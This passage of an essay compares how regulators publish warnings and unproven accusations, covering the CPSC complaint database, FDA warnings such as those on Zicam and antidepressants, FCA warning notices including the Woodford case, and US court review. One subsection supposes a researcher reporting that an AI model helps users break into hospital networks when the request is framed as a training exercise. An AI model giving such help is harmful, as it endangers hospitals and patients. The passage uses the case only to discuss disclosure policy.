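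A relayed complaint also gives CPSC less leverage than a warning. Section 6A requires CPSC to post any report that meets the conditions, so it cannot offer to hold one back in return for a repair. Publication is almost certain whether or not the firm gives way. The firm can only reduce the number of future complaints or post a comment saying it has fixed the problem.

### Are unverified complaints worth publishing?

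Unverified complaints can still be useful. If each product attracts an average of two mistaken complaints a year, arriving independently, the chance that a harmless product attracts eight or more in a year is about 0.1%. Eight complaints would therefore be a good reason to investigate, even if an official could not tell whether any one of them was mistaken. Parents could also see the pattern without waiting for CPSC to act.

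If the database covered 1,000 harmless products, about one would reach eight complaints by chance. Popular products would do so more often because more people own them, and one news story can prompt many complaints about the same thing. Ergobaby said it had sold more than a million carriers in eight years without receiving a complaint about asphyxiation. A reader learns very little from one report of a death without sales figures, which the Act does not require reports to include.

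The safeguards against error are weaker than they look. A reporter can sincerely confirm a mistaken account. A firm can comment, but Williams thought consumers would dismiss its comment as damage control. The firm may also struggle to check the facts if the reporter won't let CPSC share their name. The best argument for posting reports without proof is that requiring it would turn the database into a slower version of the warnings CPSC already issues, and people would hear about a new danger only after the agency had confirmed it.

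By June 2012, 15 months after its launch, the database held nearly 9,000 reports, or about 600 a month. Williams believed that Ergobaby's was the first legal challenge to any of them, and took this as a sign that his ruling would not cripple the system.

The lack of lawsuits is poor evidence that the reports were accurate, since most firms would not go to court over one complaint. The five claims in the GAO's audit don't give an error rate, because they cover only one kind of mistake and only reports that a firm disputed. Section 6A requires CPSC to tell Congress each year how many reports it posted and how many it corrected or removed. The number corrected or removed would give only a minimum count of errors, because a firm may not notice an error or contest it.

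### Outside reports about an AI model

Suppose an AI testing body set up a similar page. An outside researcher reports that a newly released model will help users break into hospital networks if they phrase the request as a training exercise. The body posts the report with a note that it has not verified the claim and does not endorse it.

The note would be harder to believe than CPSC's disclaimer, because CPSC cannot reproduce a baby's death, while a testing body could often try the researcher's prompts on the released model within a day. If the body has the staff to do this but posts the report without trying, the developer can reasonably call that careless. If it gets the same result, it has its own finding and the note is no longer true. If it gets a different result, the report could still be correct, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the developer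 may have changed the model since the report.

The body may also have tested the model before release, under an access agreement. It might then know that the researcher is right but be unable to publish its own results. By posting the researcher's report, it could issue a warning while denying that it had done so. Developers and journalists would soon learn to read such postings as hints. If the body instead posted only the reports it found credible, the selection would amount to an endorsement.

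Automatic rules would help. The testing body could post every report that met fixed conditions, such as naming the model version, including a full record of the prompts, and declaring who employs the researcher, since a rival developer has an obvious motive to complain. It could send each report to the developer before posting it, and mark it as not yet tested, reproduced, or tested but not reproduced. But the body would be running the page by choice, whereas CPSC can tell an angry manufacturer that Congress requires it to post reports. A developer that disliked the page could withhold its next model from testing.

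If a claim is serious and easy to test, an AI testing body can rely on the distinction between endorsing and relaying it for a few days at most. After that, the body should test the claim and publish the result under its own name. It could keep relaying reports it has no practical way to check, such as a user's account of harm from a private conversation, but the public would learn much less about the model from them.

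## Safety warnings from drug regulators

FDA can name a drug and its maker in a public warning without telling the firm first. Congress gave it this power in 1938. Section 375(b) of title 21 of the U.S. Code (2010) lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who acts through FDA, release information about food, drugs, medical devices, tobacco products or cosmetics when the Secretary judges that there is an "imminent danger to health" or that consumers are being grossly deceived. The section expressly does not prevent the Secretary from reporting the results of the department's investigations.

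The Secretary decides whether a product poses an "imminent danger", so that test is easier to meet than it sounds. Gross deception is enough on its own, so FDA can warn people about a pill that is harmless but useless. The sentence about investigations also leaves room to publish findings about products that meet neither test.

Section 375 requires none of the steps that CPSC must follow under section 6(b). FDA doesn't have to wait 15 days, invite the firm's comments or publish them, and the section sets no procedure for retracting a mistake. Other laws still protect trade secrets.

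### The Hoxsey posters

Harry Hoxsey's clinics sold a herbal treatment for cancer. In April 1956 FDA publicly warned that his preparations were worthless and dangerous, because some contained potassium iodide, which the agency said made tumours grow faster. According to WETA's *Cancer War* (2015), FDA had never before publicly denounced a cancer cure as a fraud. In 1957 it asked post offices across the country to display a poster headed "Public Beware!"

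Hoxsey sued to stop the posters. He argued that section 375 was unconstitutional because it gave him no notice or hearing. In *Hoxsey Cancer Clinic v. Folsom* (1957), Judge Holtzoff rejected the claim without a trial. He reasoned that an agency must hold a hearing before it decides somebody's rights or orders somebody to act, but FDA had done neither. He added that officials could have issued the warning even if section 375 did not exist, just as they had recently urged people to get vaccinated against polio. Hoxsey could sue for libel damages if the poster was false, but a court would not block the poster. Holtzoff left open whether officials would be immune from such a suit.

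This is a short opinion from a single district judge, and its central distinction is convenient for agencies but not very convincing. A poster telling cancer patients that a treatment is worthless is meant to keep them away from the clinic, as an order to close it would. Under Holtzoff's reasoning, an agency that cannot order the clinic to close owes it fewer procedural protections than an agency that can.

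The FDA had other ways to act against Hoxsey besides the poster. WETA recounts that a federal marshal confiscated 500,000 doses of his medicine, and that the government destroyed them after a jury ruled against him. A seizure removes only the medicine that officials can find, while a poster can reach patients before they visit the clinic.

### What FDA can order off the market

When Gellhorn studied FDA in the early 1970s, it could not order a food recall. Congress has since filled most of the gaps, but not the one for ordinary drugs:

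| Product | Can FDA order a recall? |
|---|---|
| Food, including infant formula and dietary supplements | Yes; for most food, since 2011 |
| Medical devices | Yes |
| Tobacco products | Yes, since 2009 |
| Cosmetics | Yes, under a 2022 law |
| Vaccines, blood products and other biological products | Yes, for a batch that presents a serious hazard |
| Human tissue for transplant | Yes |
| Controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers | Yes, since 2018 |
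| All other drugs, whether prescription, over-the-counter or homeopathic | No |

Congress granted the 2018 power in response to the opioid crisis. It had granted no such power after an earlier scandal over contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*. For the drugs in the last row, FDA still has the slow court remedies of Gellhorn's day, and it can withdraw its approval of a drug after offering the firm a hearing. Withdrawal is also slow, and FDA can't use it against products that never needed approval.

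A firm can therefore refuse to recall a drug. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the maker of Hyland's homeopathic teething products had not agreed to a recall after FDA raised concerns about inconsistent amounts of belladonna, a poisonous plant. Most drug recalls happen without such a refusal. FDA's *Office of Compliance Annual Report 2025* counts 321 drug recall events that year, covering 755 products, but as with CPSC's recalls, the total does not measure the agency's leverage.

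### How a drug safety communication is made

FDA's usual public notice about a newly discovered risk of a medicine is called a drug safety communication. It is generally addressed to doctors and patients, and most concern drugs that FDA wants to keep on the market. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Signal.** Reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers, or results from a new study, suggest that a drug may be causing harm.
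2. **Review.** FDA staff look for other explanations and compare the reports with trials and medical records. They must decide whether to warn at once or wait for better evidence.
3. **Wording.** The notice describes the possible harm, how sure FDA is that the drug causes it, and what people should do. Often the advice is to keep taking the drug until they have spoken to a doctor.
4. **Contact with the firm.** If FDA wants a new warning on the label, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to propose the text or object, and FDA can eventually order the change. Section 375 requires no such exchange before a public notice.
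5. **Publication and update.** FDA posts the notice and may later strengthen, narrow or withdraw the warning.

Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, went through most of this sequence. FDA published early communications about possible psychiatric side effects while still reviewing them, then changed the label. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of the health system for US veterans, found that prescribing fell afterwards, and that it fell 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The study could not isolate FDA's effect because the veterans' system had issued its own warnings and prescribing guidance. In 2016, FDA removed the most prominent warning from the label after a large trial showed that the psychiatric risk was lower than it had suspected. Some smokers had presumably gone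 without a useful drug in the meantime.

In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses safety signals. The agency coordinates announcements with national regulators, and they normally give one another at least 24 hours' notice before publishing. The manufacturer often sends doctors the warning in a letter whose text the regulators have agreed. Firms have good reason to send the letter because European authorities can suspend a medicine's authorisation. Doctors who receive it also know that the firm is not disputing the advice.

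### Zicam

Matrixx Initiatives, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, had no such role in the warning about its product. Zicam nasal gel and swabs contained zinc and were sold without FDA approval, which the agency did not require for homeopathic products. On 16 June 2009 FDA told consumers to stop using them. It had received more than 130 reports since 1999 of people losing their sense of smell, some permanently. All of these reports came from doctors and patients, according to Associated Press' *FDA says Zicam nasal spray can cause loss of smell* (2009), while Matrixx held more than 800 further complaints.

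In its letter to the company, FDA wrote cautiously that the products "may pose a serious risk" (*Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. AKA Zicam LLC 6/16/09*, 2009). Few consumers would have read the letter. The Associated Press story opened by reporting, less cautiously, that the products "can permanently damage the sense of smell".

Matrixx's shares fell by more than half before Nasdaq halted trading, their largest fall within a day since the company went public in 1996, Pettypiece reported for Bloomberg. They were down 68% at their lowest that afternoon, according to Fierce Pharma's *Matrixx slides 68% after FDA warning on Zicam*. By the end of September they were at $5.68, about 70% below their price before the warning.

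The company immediately withdrew both products and offered refunds, but it called FDA's action unwarranted and said it was surprised that FDA had not contacted it first (Matrixx Initiatives, 2009). That November, its lawyers wrote that FDA had known about the complaints since at least 2005 and still would not share its analysis, and they asked the agency to withdraw the warning publicly (Matrixx Initiatives, *Response to Warning Letter*, 2009). FDA refused in March 2010.

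The accounts in Matrixx Initiatives' *Form 10-K* (2010) compare the year before the warning with the year that followed:

| Net sales, year to 31 March | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal cold remedies | $42.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Oral cold remedies | $35.6 million | $44.8 million |
| Allergy and sinus products | $21.9 million | $16.3 million |
| All products | $111.6 million | $67.3 million |

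Customers who switched to the oral remedies may account for about a quarter of the lost nasal sales. Sales of allergy and sinus products fell by 26%, although FDA had not warned about them. Many of these were also nasal gels sold under the Zicam name, so the warning probably deterred some buyers, but the accounts do not establish the cause. Matrixx also set aside $9.2 million for the recall and wrote down its assets by $23.9 million.

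The number of complaints does not show whether FDA was right. Matrixx had sold more than 35 million packages, so the 930 or so complaints amount to about one for every 38,000. Colds themselves are a common cause of smell loss, as the company stressed, and people used Zicam when they had colds. If one cold in 10,000 caused lasting loss of smell, and each package treated one cold, 3,500 users would have lost it even if Zicam were harmless. But most people who suffer a side effect never report it, so the low rate of complaints is not evidence that the product was safe. The company's lawyers cited ten federal rulings that rejected the scientific evidence against Zicam. Those courts were judging whether the evidence was reliable enough to use in a lawsuit for damages, while FDA had to decide whether people should risk a permanent injury to shorten a cold. Even a modest probability of harm makes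 that risk not worth taking.

Matrixx responded to FDA's published warning rather than the threat of one, since by its own account it had no idea that a warning was coming. An agency that publishes without notice protects consumers sooner, but it gives up the chance to negotiate while the firm still has a market to protect. Matrixx also faced pressure beyond the publicity. FDA's letter accused it of breaking the law, which raised the possibility of a seizure or an injunction. Three retail chains accounted for about half its sales, and they were unlikely to want to stock a product that FDA had told customers to throw away.

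### Do doctors change what they prescribe?

For a prescription drug, a warning has to persuade doctors before it costs the manufacturer much. The broadest evidence comes from a 2012 systematic review by Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues, which covered 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or classes of drug. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes* summarises the results by the type of advice:

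- **Test patients more often:** little effect, or a temporary one.
- **Do not prescribe two drugs together:** effective, but often only after months or years.
- **Do not use the drug in a particular group:** often a large fall in that group, and a modest fall among patients who were not at risk.

Researchers use the term "spillover" when a warning also reduces a drug's use among patients who are not at risk. Spillover increases the sales a firm can expect to lose, and so gives the regulator more leverage, but it also leaves some patients without a drug that might have helped them.

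Warnings seem to work better when they give clear instructions. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* examined warnings issued in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia in Scotland. It found much stronger evidence of an effect from the 2004 warning, and attributed the difference to how regulators had designed and distributed the warnings. Warnings also affect new prescriptions more than existing ones, according to earlier research cited in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs. A firm with many long-term patients therefore stands to lose less from a warning than a firm that depends on new patients.

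Many studies only compare prescribing before and after a warning, so a decline that had already begun can look like an effect of the warning. An interrupted time series avoids this error by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring how far prescribing departs from it. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or more mixed effects. Its own results on a letter to doctors about the bladder drug mirabegron fit that pattern.

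### The dispute over antidepressants

FDA's warning about antidepressants and young people is the one researchers have studied most. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that, in clinical trials, children and adolescents taking the drugs had about twice the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour as those taking a placebo, though none of the participants killed themselves. FDA issued its first warning in October 2003. It required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, in January 2005, and extended it in May 2007 to people aged up to 24. FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, not to stop treating them.

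Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, used an interrupted time series covering millions of members of 11 US health plans. They counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts. These are the changes relative to the earlier trend in the second year after the warnings:

| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
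|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | −31.0% | +21.7% |
| 18 to 29 | −24.3% | +33.7% |
| 30 to 64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (could be chance) |

The FDA never aimed its antidepressant warning at people over 30, but their use of the drugs still fell, by about half as much as adolescents' use. The increases in poisonings look smaller in absolute terms, at about two extra cases per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults. Suicide deaths did not change in any age group.

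The argument that the warnings did harm depends on three claims: that they reduced treatment, that less treatment left more people depressed, and that more people attempted suicide as a result. A commentary on The Mental Elf, a mental health research blog, points out that Lu and colleagues assumed antidepressants relieve depression in these patients. Poisonings are also a rough proxy for suicide attempts, since some are accidents and many attempts involve other methods. Heavy media coverage accompanied the warnings, so the study could not separate the effects of the two.

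*Duty to Warn*, a paper that defends the warning, points to psychotherapy as a replacement for the drugs, citing research in which young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to receive it. It also reports that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. If lower use caused the poisonings, they should have declined as prescribing recovered, and researchers could check whether they did. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* also found only temporary changes in the Netherlands and Britain, where use of the main class of antidepressants doubled between 2000 and 2010.

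In *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020) argue that opponents of the warning misused ecological studies, which compare trends across whole populations. Such studies can show that suicides rose as prescriptions fell, but not whether the people who died had gone without treatment.

A more recent systematic review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), supports the critics of the warning. Led by Stephen Soumerai, it found 34 studies and kept the 11 with sufficiently strong designs. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40%, antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%, and drug poisonings and suicides rose abruptly. According to HMP Global Learning Network, only one study had tested whether doctors monitored patients more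 closely, as FDA intended. Soumerai concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good. He was also an author of the 2014 study, so the review is not a wholly independent check on it.

The fall in treatment is well established, including among people the warnings were not about. The rise in poisonings is plausible evidence of harm, but the evidence that the warnings caused additional deaths is weaker, because Lu and colleagues found no change in suicides. The FDA issued the warnings nationwide, so researchers had no unwarned group of Americans for comparison. It could have introduced them region by region, but that would have meant temporarily withholding them from families it believed were at risk.

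## Naming a financial firm before its case is decided

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses and supervises financial firms, from fund managers to companies that handle compensation claims. When it plans to punish a firm, it can publish the accusation in a warning notice statement before it decides the case.

Section 391 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* used to bar the regulator from publishing a warning notice or any details of it. Parliament relaxed the rule in 2012. Neither side may publish the notice itself, but the FCA may now publish whatever information about the matter it considers appropriate. The recipient may publish only the details the FCA has already released, so a firm that finds the FCA's summary selective can't answer by releasing the whole notice.

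### From investigation to tribunal

A contested case goes through roughly these stages, most of which appear in FCA's *ENFG 4.2 Publicity of statutory notices* (2025), a chapter of its enforcement guide:

1. **Investigation.** The FCA gathers evidence, normally without announcing it.
2. **Warning notice.** It tells the firm or individual what penalty it proposes and why.
3. **Consultation.** If the FCA's Regulatory Decisions Committee (RDC) thinks publicity appropriate, it asks the recipient for comments.
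4. **Fairness test.** The FCA may not publish if it believes that doing so would be unfair to the recipient, harm consumers' interests or threaten the stability of the financial system.
5. **Publication.** The statement summarises the alleged facts.
6. **Representations.** The recipient argues its case to the RDC, which decides whether to issue a decision notice.
7. **Tribunal.** The recipient can refer a decision notice to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA and reaches its own decision.

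A recipient who objects during the FCA's consultation must give "clear and convincing evidence" of disproportionate damage, such as insolvency, the loss of a livelihood or harm to health. Arguments about whether the accusation is correct do not count at this stage, so an innocent firm with healthy finances has a weaker case against being named than a guilty firm close to bankruptcy. The CPSC, however, must take reasonable steps to check accuracy before it names a manufacturer.

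The FCA expects to name firms but not individuals, because publicity this early will normally harm a person more than it benefits the public. It may still name someone if it can't describe the case without identifying them, if other people might otherwise fall under suspicion, or if naming them would protect consumers, maintain confidence in the market or quash rumours.

Every statement must make clear that the notice is not the FCA's final decision, that the recipient can still make representations, and that the tribunal can reconsider any decision that follows. If the FCA later drops the case, it must say so on its website. It normally leaves statements online for at least six years.

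The power covers only notices that propose a disciplinary measure, such as a fine or a suspension. The FCA can't use it when it proposes only to ban an individual or cancel a firm's permission, which are the measures meant to protect the public. The FCA publishes the statements mainly to be open about enforcement. It numbers them by year, and the best-known one, 24/3, was apparently the third of 2024. That one came out in April, which suggests about ten a year if that pace was typical.

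### Neil Woodford

Neil Woodford was one of Britain's most famous fund managers. His main fund held more than £10.1 billion in 2017, but much of the money was in assets he could not sell quickly. When too many investors asked for their money back in June 2019, the fund froze withdrawals. About 300,000 people still had money in it, according to LBC's *FCA seeks injunction against Neil Woodford and investment platform*.

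The FCA sent Woodford and his firm warning notices on 19 February 2024 and published a statement about them on 11 April. The FCA's *Warning Notice Statement 24/3* (2024) alleged that the firm had made unreasonable investment decisions as money left the fund, and that Woodford had a "defective and unreasonably narrow understanding" of his responsibilities. The firm had his name, so the FCA could hardly have described its alleged failings without identifying him.

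Neil Woodford's lawyers called the FCA's findings unprecedented and misconceived. In August 2025 the FCA decided to fine him £5,888,800 and his firm £40 million, and to ban him from managing funds for retail investors. Both referred the decisions to the Upper Tribunal, so the fines had no immediate effect (ShareSoc, *Woodford fines announced*). The findings were still provisional in June 2026 (Thomas, *FCA launches legal action against former fund manager Neil Woodford*), more than two years after the FCA had published the accusation.

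### The attempt to name firms sooner

The FCA issues a warning notice after it has finished investigating. In February 2024 it proposed to name more firms at the start of an investigation, when it might have little more than a suspicion. Its policy at the time was to announce an investigation only in "exceptional circumstances". According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the FCA wanted to replace that test with a "public interest decision-making framework", which critics called "name and shame".

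Consumer groups wanted even more openness, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had recommended greater transparency in 2022. Industry bodies largely opposed the plan. The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, publicly urged the FCA to reconsider, and a House of Lords committee criticised the plan. The FCA abandoned it in March 2025.

The policy that took effect in June 2025 kept the exceptional-circumstances test for most licensed firms. Medvinskaia, Samuels and Sheridan (2026), in *R (Claims Protection Agency Limited) v The Financial Conduct Authority*, describe three other situations in which the FCA may publicise an investigation. It may name a firm suspected of operating without authorisation if that would warn consumers or help the investigation. It may confirm an investigation that the firm has already made public. It may also describe an investigation without naming the firm, to educate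 the public or encourage other firms to comply.

The FCA plans to monitor the policy by asking why whistleblowers and witnesses came forward and by surveying confidence in its enforcement. Neither method will measure whether customers lost less money.

### The Claims Protection Agency goes to court

The first publicised challenge came within months. The Claims Protection Agency used names such as Martin's Tips and Karen's Claims to advertise for people who might be owed compensation for mis-sold car loans, and referred them to law firms. In one promotional video, the boxer Tyson Fury suggested that drivers could be owed up to £4,000, according to The Independent's *Claims firm investigated by watchdog over car finance sales tactics*. The FCA expected an average payout of about £700 per loan under its own scheme, which people could use for free.

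FCA staff first recommended an anonymous announcement because similar misconduct was widespread among claims firms and the staff saw nothing exceptional about this one. The official making the decision asked them to reconsider, partly because customers who knew about the investigation might withdraw before losing 30% of their compensation in fees. The staff then recommended naming the firm, and the FCA gave it 24 hours' notice, according to Lewis Silkin's *High Court dismisses challenge to FCA's decision to name firm in investigation* (2025).

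The firm sued under the pseudonym CIT. Mr Justice Fordham accepted that, to be announced, an investigation must be exceptional compared with other investigations, since every case is serious enough to investigate. The FCA also needed a reason to name the firm, beyond its reasons for announcing the investigation. The judge found some of the FCA's reasoning weak, but held that its wish to alert this firm's customers was a specific enough reason to name it. He dismissed the case on 23 October 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 19 December.

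The FCA named the firm in January 2026, four months after giving notice, and stressed that it had not reached any conclusions about a breach. It had promised the court to stay silent while an appeal was possible. The judge ordered the firm to pay £32,000 of the FCA's costs, according to *First challenge to investigation publicity announcement* (2025), a modest sum for a four-month delay. The firm only postponed the announcement, whereas Ergobaby's lawsuit had stopped CPSC from posting a report about its baby carrier.

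### Fairness to the accused

Critics of early publicity argue that people treat an accusation as a finding. Even if the accusation later fails, the firm will already have lost customers, and few of them will see the correction.

The coverage of Woodford gives this some support. Bloomberg's *Woodford Had 'Defective' Understanding of Risk, Watchdog Says* (2024) explained that a warning notice precedes a final decision, but its headline did not. The FCA made confusion more likely by announcing the allegations in the same press release as its findings against Link, the company that was supposed to oversee Woodford's firm.

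Tribunal rulings suggest how much can change between an accusation and the end of a case. Heather Dunne advised people on pension transfers for a firm owned by Richard Fenech, and Crispin Odey founded an asset management company. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* and Mishcon de Reya's *Examining The Upper Tribunal's Decision In Odey v FCA* (2026) report what the tribunal did with their penalties in 2026:

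| Person | Fine set by the FCA | Fine after the tribunal | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heather Dunne | £399,817 | £41,230 | Upheld |
| Richard Fenech | £270,646 | £16,046 | Upheld |
| Crispin Odey | £1,835,200 | £1,529,374 | Upheld |

The tribunal found serious misconduct by all three. Someone who believed the FCA would have been right about that, but badly wrong about the scale of Dunne's and Fenech's misconduct. The FCA wanted Dunne to give up all her income from pension transfers, but the tribunal settled on 18%, the share of clients it found she had advised badly.

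The FCA can also be wrong about the whole case. In November 2025, it decided to cancel the permissions of BriceAmery Capital, a small investment firm that had refused to pay an ombudsman's award. The firm insisted that the complainant was an impostor. The FCA agreed after a video call with the complainant, and dropped the case in April 2026. According to Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal refuses £1.1m costs claim against FCA in BriceAmery Capital case*, the judge accepted that the decision had been wrong but thought it reasonable given what the FCA knew at the time.

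These cases don't show how often the FCA is wrong, because people are more likely to go to the tribunal when they think it is. The cases had also all passed the decision notice stage, and accusations at the start of an investigation are presumably less reliable, since the FCA has gathered less evidence by then.

The FCA replies that criminal charges and civil claims are public before anyone decides them, and that its statements treat regulatory cases the same way. The comparison is reasonable, but a criminal defendant can answer the charge in open court, while a firm makes its case to the RDC in private. A better reply, at least for investigations, is that anonymity can also be unfair. The FCA had written to 18 claims firms about their advertising. If it had then announced an investigation into one of them without naming it, customers could have suspected any of the 18.

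Calling an accusation provisional is also more honest when someone else will eventually decide whether it is true, as the Upper Tribunal does for the FCA. An AI testing body could copy the FCA's consultation and cautious wording, but its findings could stay provisional forever unless it arranged for an independent laboratory to repeat its tests.

### Protecting customers while the case runs

The argument for early publicity is that customers may keep losing money before the regulator decides its case. A Claims Protection Agency customer expecting £4,000 would keep £2,800 after a 30% fee. On a £700 payout, the customer would keep £490, which is £210 less than through the free scheme. Someone who learns this after the payout cannot easily recover the fee. The choice was less clear than the FCA suggested, though, because a group of MPs and peers thought some drivers could get more compensation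 through the courts.

Protection is a much weaker justification for the Woodford statement. By April 2024, Woodford's investors had been unable to withdraw their money for nearly five years, and no warning could help them get it out. The statement may have helped people decide whether to trust him in future, since he launched a blog later that month.

Naming a firm earlier can save customers more money, but the regulator then knows less about whether the firm did anything wrong. The case for naming is therefore strongest when customers can still act on the news and the harm to them is hard to undo. The FCA's 2025 policy is fairly close to this standard for suspected unauthorised firms. For licensed firms, the case for naming depends on whether the FCA could protect customers without publicity.

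A regulator can often protect consumers, at least partly, without naming the firm. The Claims Protection Agency had stopped taking on customers and withdrawn its advertisements in August 2025, before the FCA decided to name it. That left only its existing customers to warn. The firm could have written to them, but a firm under investigation may play down the problem, and people who signed up with "Karen's Claims" might not recognise the company's real name.

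### What the licence adds

The Claims Protection Agency made those changes through a "voluntary requirement", a restriction that a firm asks the FCA to place on its licence. The FCA had sent the firm a draft of the requirement and invited it to apply. A firm knows that the FCA can restrict or cancel its permission to operate, so its cooperation is poor evidence of what publicity can achieve.

Consultation Claims Limited, the next claims firm the FCA named, is a clearer example. It faced allegations that it had signed people up without their consent, in some cases with forged signatures. In December 2025 it agreed to stop taking on customers and to write to all its existing ones, offering to let them leave for free. The FCA lifted the restrictions in March 2026, after the firm had complied. In June the FCA named it anyway, so that people who had unknowingly been signed up could complain.

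The announcement may have reached people who had ignored the letter. But it also showed other firms that fixing a problem will not necessarily keep their names out of the press. A body whose only leverage is publicity would weaken that leverage if it often named firms that had fixed their problems, but the FCA can do so because firms need its permission to do business.

Woodford's new venture, W4.0, had no FCA licence to lose. It is a subscription platform, registered in the United Arab Emirates, that publishes his commentary on investments. The FCA warned him in August 2025 that he might need authorisation. In June 2026 it announced that it was seeking an injunction against him and the company for giving investment advice without authorisation. *We do not accept the FCA's characterisation* (Grice, 2026) reports W4.0's complaint that the FCA had gone public before serving the court papers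 and while talks continued. The company also said that it had changed its service at each stage of nine months of talks. If so, the FCA obtained concessions from a firm it did not license, though the firm knew that the FCA could take it to court.

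## When courts will review a damaging government statement

An English judge examined the FCA's reasons for naming the Claims Protection Agency before the FCA published its announcement. In the United States, a firm that sues over an agency's public statement usually loses before a judge examines the agency's reasons. ACUS's *Appendix C*, a table of 30 federal cases on agency publicity and disclosure from 1974 to 2014, includes a few suits that survived the government's first objections, but none in which a court ordered an agency to retract a press release or stop issuing them.

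The firm can argue that the agency had no authority to make the statement, abused its discretion, violated the Constitution, or owes the firm compensation. Each argument faces a different obstacle.

### Authority to speak

The leading case on authority involved Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, a chain of charm schools. In February 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, issued a complaint accusing the company of misleading prospective students. Cinderella asked the FTC to decide the case before announcing the complaint, but the FTC refused and issued a news release on 3 March. According to the company, students then cancelled courses and financial institutions began asking questions. A district judge barred further releases until the FTC had finished the case.

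The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the trial judge in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools Inc* (1968), relying on a clause that lets the FTC publish information it has obtained when it considers this "expedient in the public interest". The judges accepted that the release would seriously damage the schools' name, and thought its note explaining that a complaint is not a finding would help very little. But they held that the damage did not violate the schools' legal rights. Judge Robinson agreed with the result, but added that the FTC had to consider the harm to a firm before deciding to publish.

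Gellhorn thought that such a general clause could not authorise publicity as a punishment. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to impose a sanction without legal authority, and he argued that its definition of "sanction" is broad enough to cover a damaging press release. The act's 1946 legislative history supports him, since it describes publicity as something agencies may not use as a penalty unless the law authorises it. As far as Gellhorn could tell in 1973, no firm had made this argument in court.

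Many agencies have no publicity clause. The Public Health Service relied on implied authority to warn people about smoking, and Gellhorn accepted that it could. A more recent case suggests that such authority has limits. During the Covid pandemic, FDA used social media to tell people to stop taking ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, for the virus. Three doctors sued, and in *Apter v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2023) the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi let their claim go ahead, reasoning that FDA could inform the public about the drug but had no authority to give medical advice. FDA settled in 2024 and removed the posts, so no court reached a final judgment. The court's distinction is awkward for safety warnings, because a warning that a heater can catch fire also needs to tell people to unplug it.

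### Final agency action

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a firm sue only over a "final agency action". In *Hearst Radio v. FCC* (1948), a broadcaster claimed that the Federal Communications Commission had published a report containing false statements about its Baltimore station. The appeals court in Washington held that publishing the report was not an agency action at all, so it could not consider whether the statements were true.

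In 1983 the same court found it "troubling" that the rule would prevent review even of information that an agency admitted was false. In *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988), it accepted that publicity might count as a reviewable sanction if the agency meant to penalise someone or if the statement was false. Two agencies had published a guide that recommended only two of the 13 types of federally certified respirator for asbestos work, though manufacturers could still legally sell the other 11. The court found neither falsehood nor an intent to penalise, and held that harm to the manufacturers was not enough by itself.

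The Supreme Court set out the current test for whether an agency action is final in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must either determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A warning often meets only the first condition. A firm may lose half its customers because of the warning, but it keeps its licence and has no new legal duty.

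In 2012, a former drug company executive called Harkonen lost a lawsuit over a Justice Department press release. The department had issued it after his conviction for fraud, and it quoted an FBI agent who said that Harkonen had falsified test results. The government had accused him only of misrepresenting them. He asked for a correction under the Information Quality Act, which requires agencies to have procedures for correcting the information they publish. The department refused because its guidelines exempt press releases. As ACUS summarises the ruling, the judge accepted that the refusal had practical consequences for Harkonen but found that it had no legal ones. She also held that the act gives nobody a right to sue for a correction.

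A warning works almost entirely through its practical consequences, so a test that ignores them will exclude most warnings from review, even when an agency uses them deliberately. In a 1975 case, a Texas judge acknowledged that a government warning could be "an economic death knell" for a product, but ruled that the warning was not final. The argument for the test is that almost any government research can hurt somebody's business. When tobacco companies challenged an official report that classified tobacco smoke as a carcinogen, the appeals court in Virginia said that people should contest such reports through politics.

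Firms do better in court when Congress has set conditions for publication, because a judge can check whether the agency met them. That helped Ergobaby, whose suit concerned a database with detailed statutory rules. It may also have helped Dreamland Baby, the sleep sack maker, since the judge who ruled in its case in 2025 and 2026 examined CPSC's reasons much as a court would examine the reasons for a formal decision. But CPSC has statutory duties on accuracy and retraction that most agencies lack, so firms named by other agencies may not benefit from these cases.

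### Reputation and the Constitution

The Constitution bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing. In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), the Attorney General had put several organisations on a published list of Communist groups without first giving them a hearing. The Supreme Court let them challenge the listing, though the justices in the majority gave different reasons.

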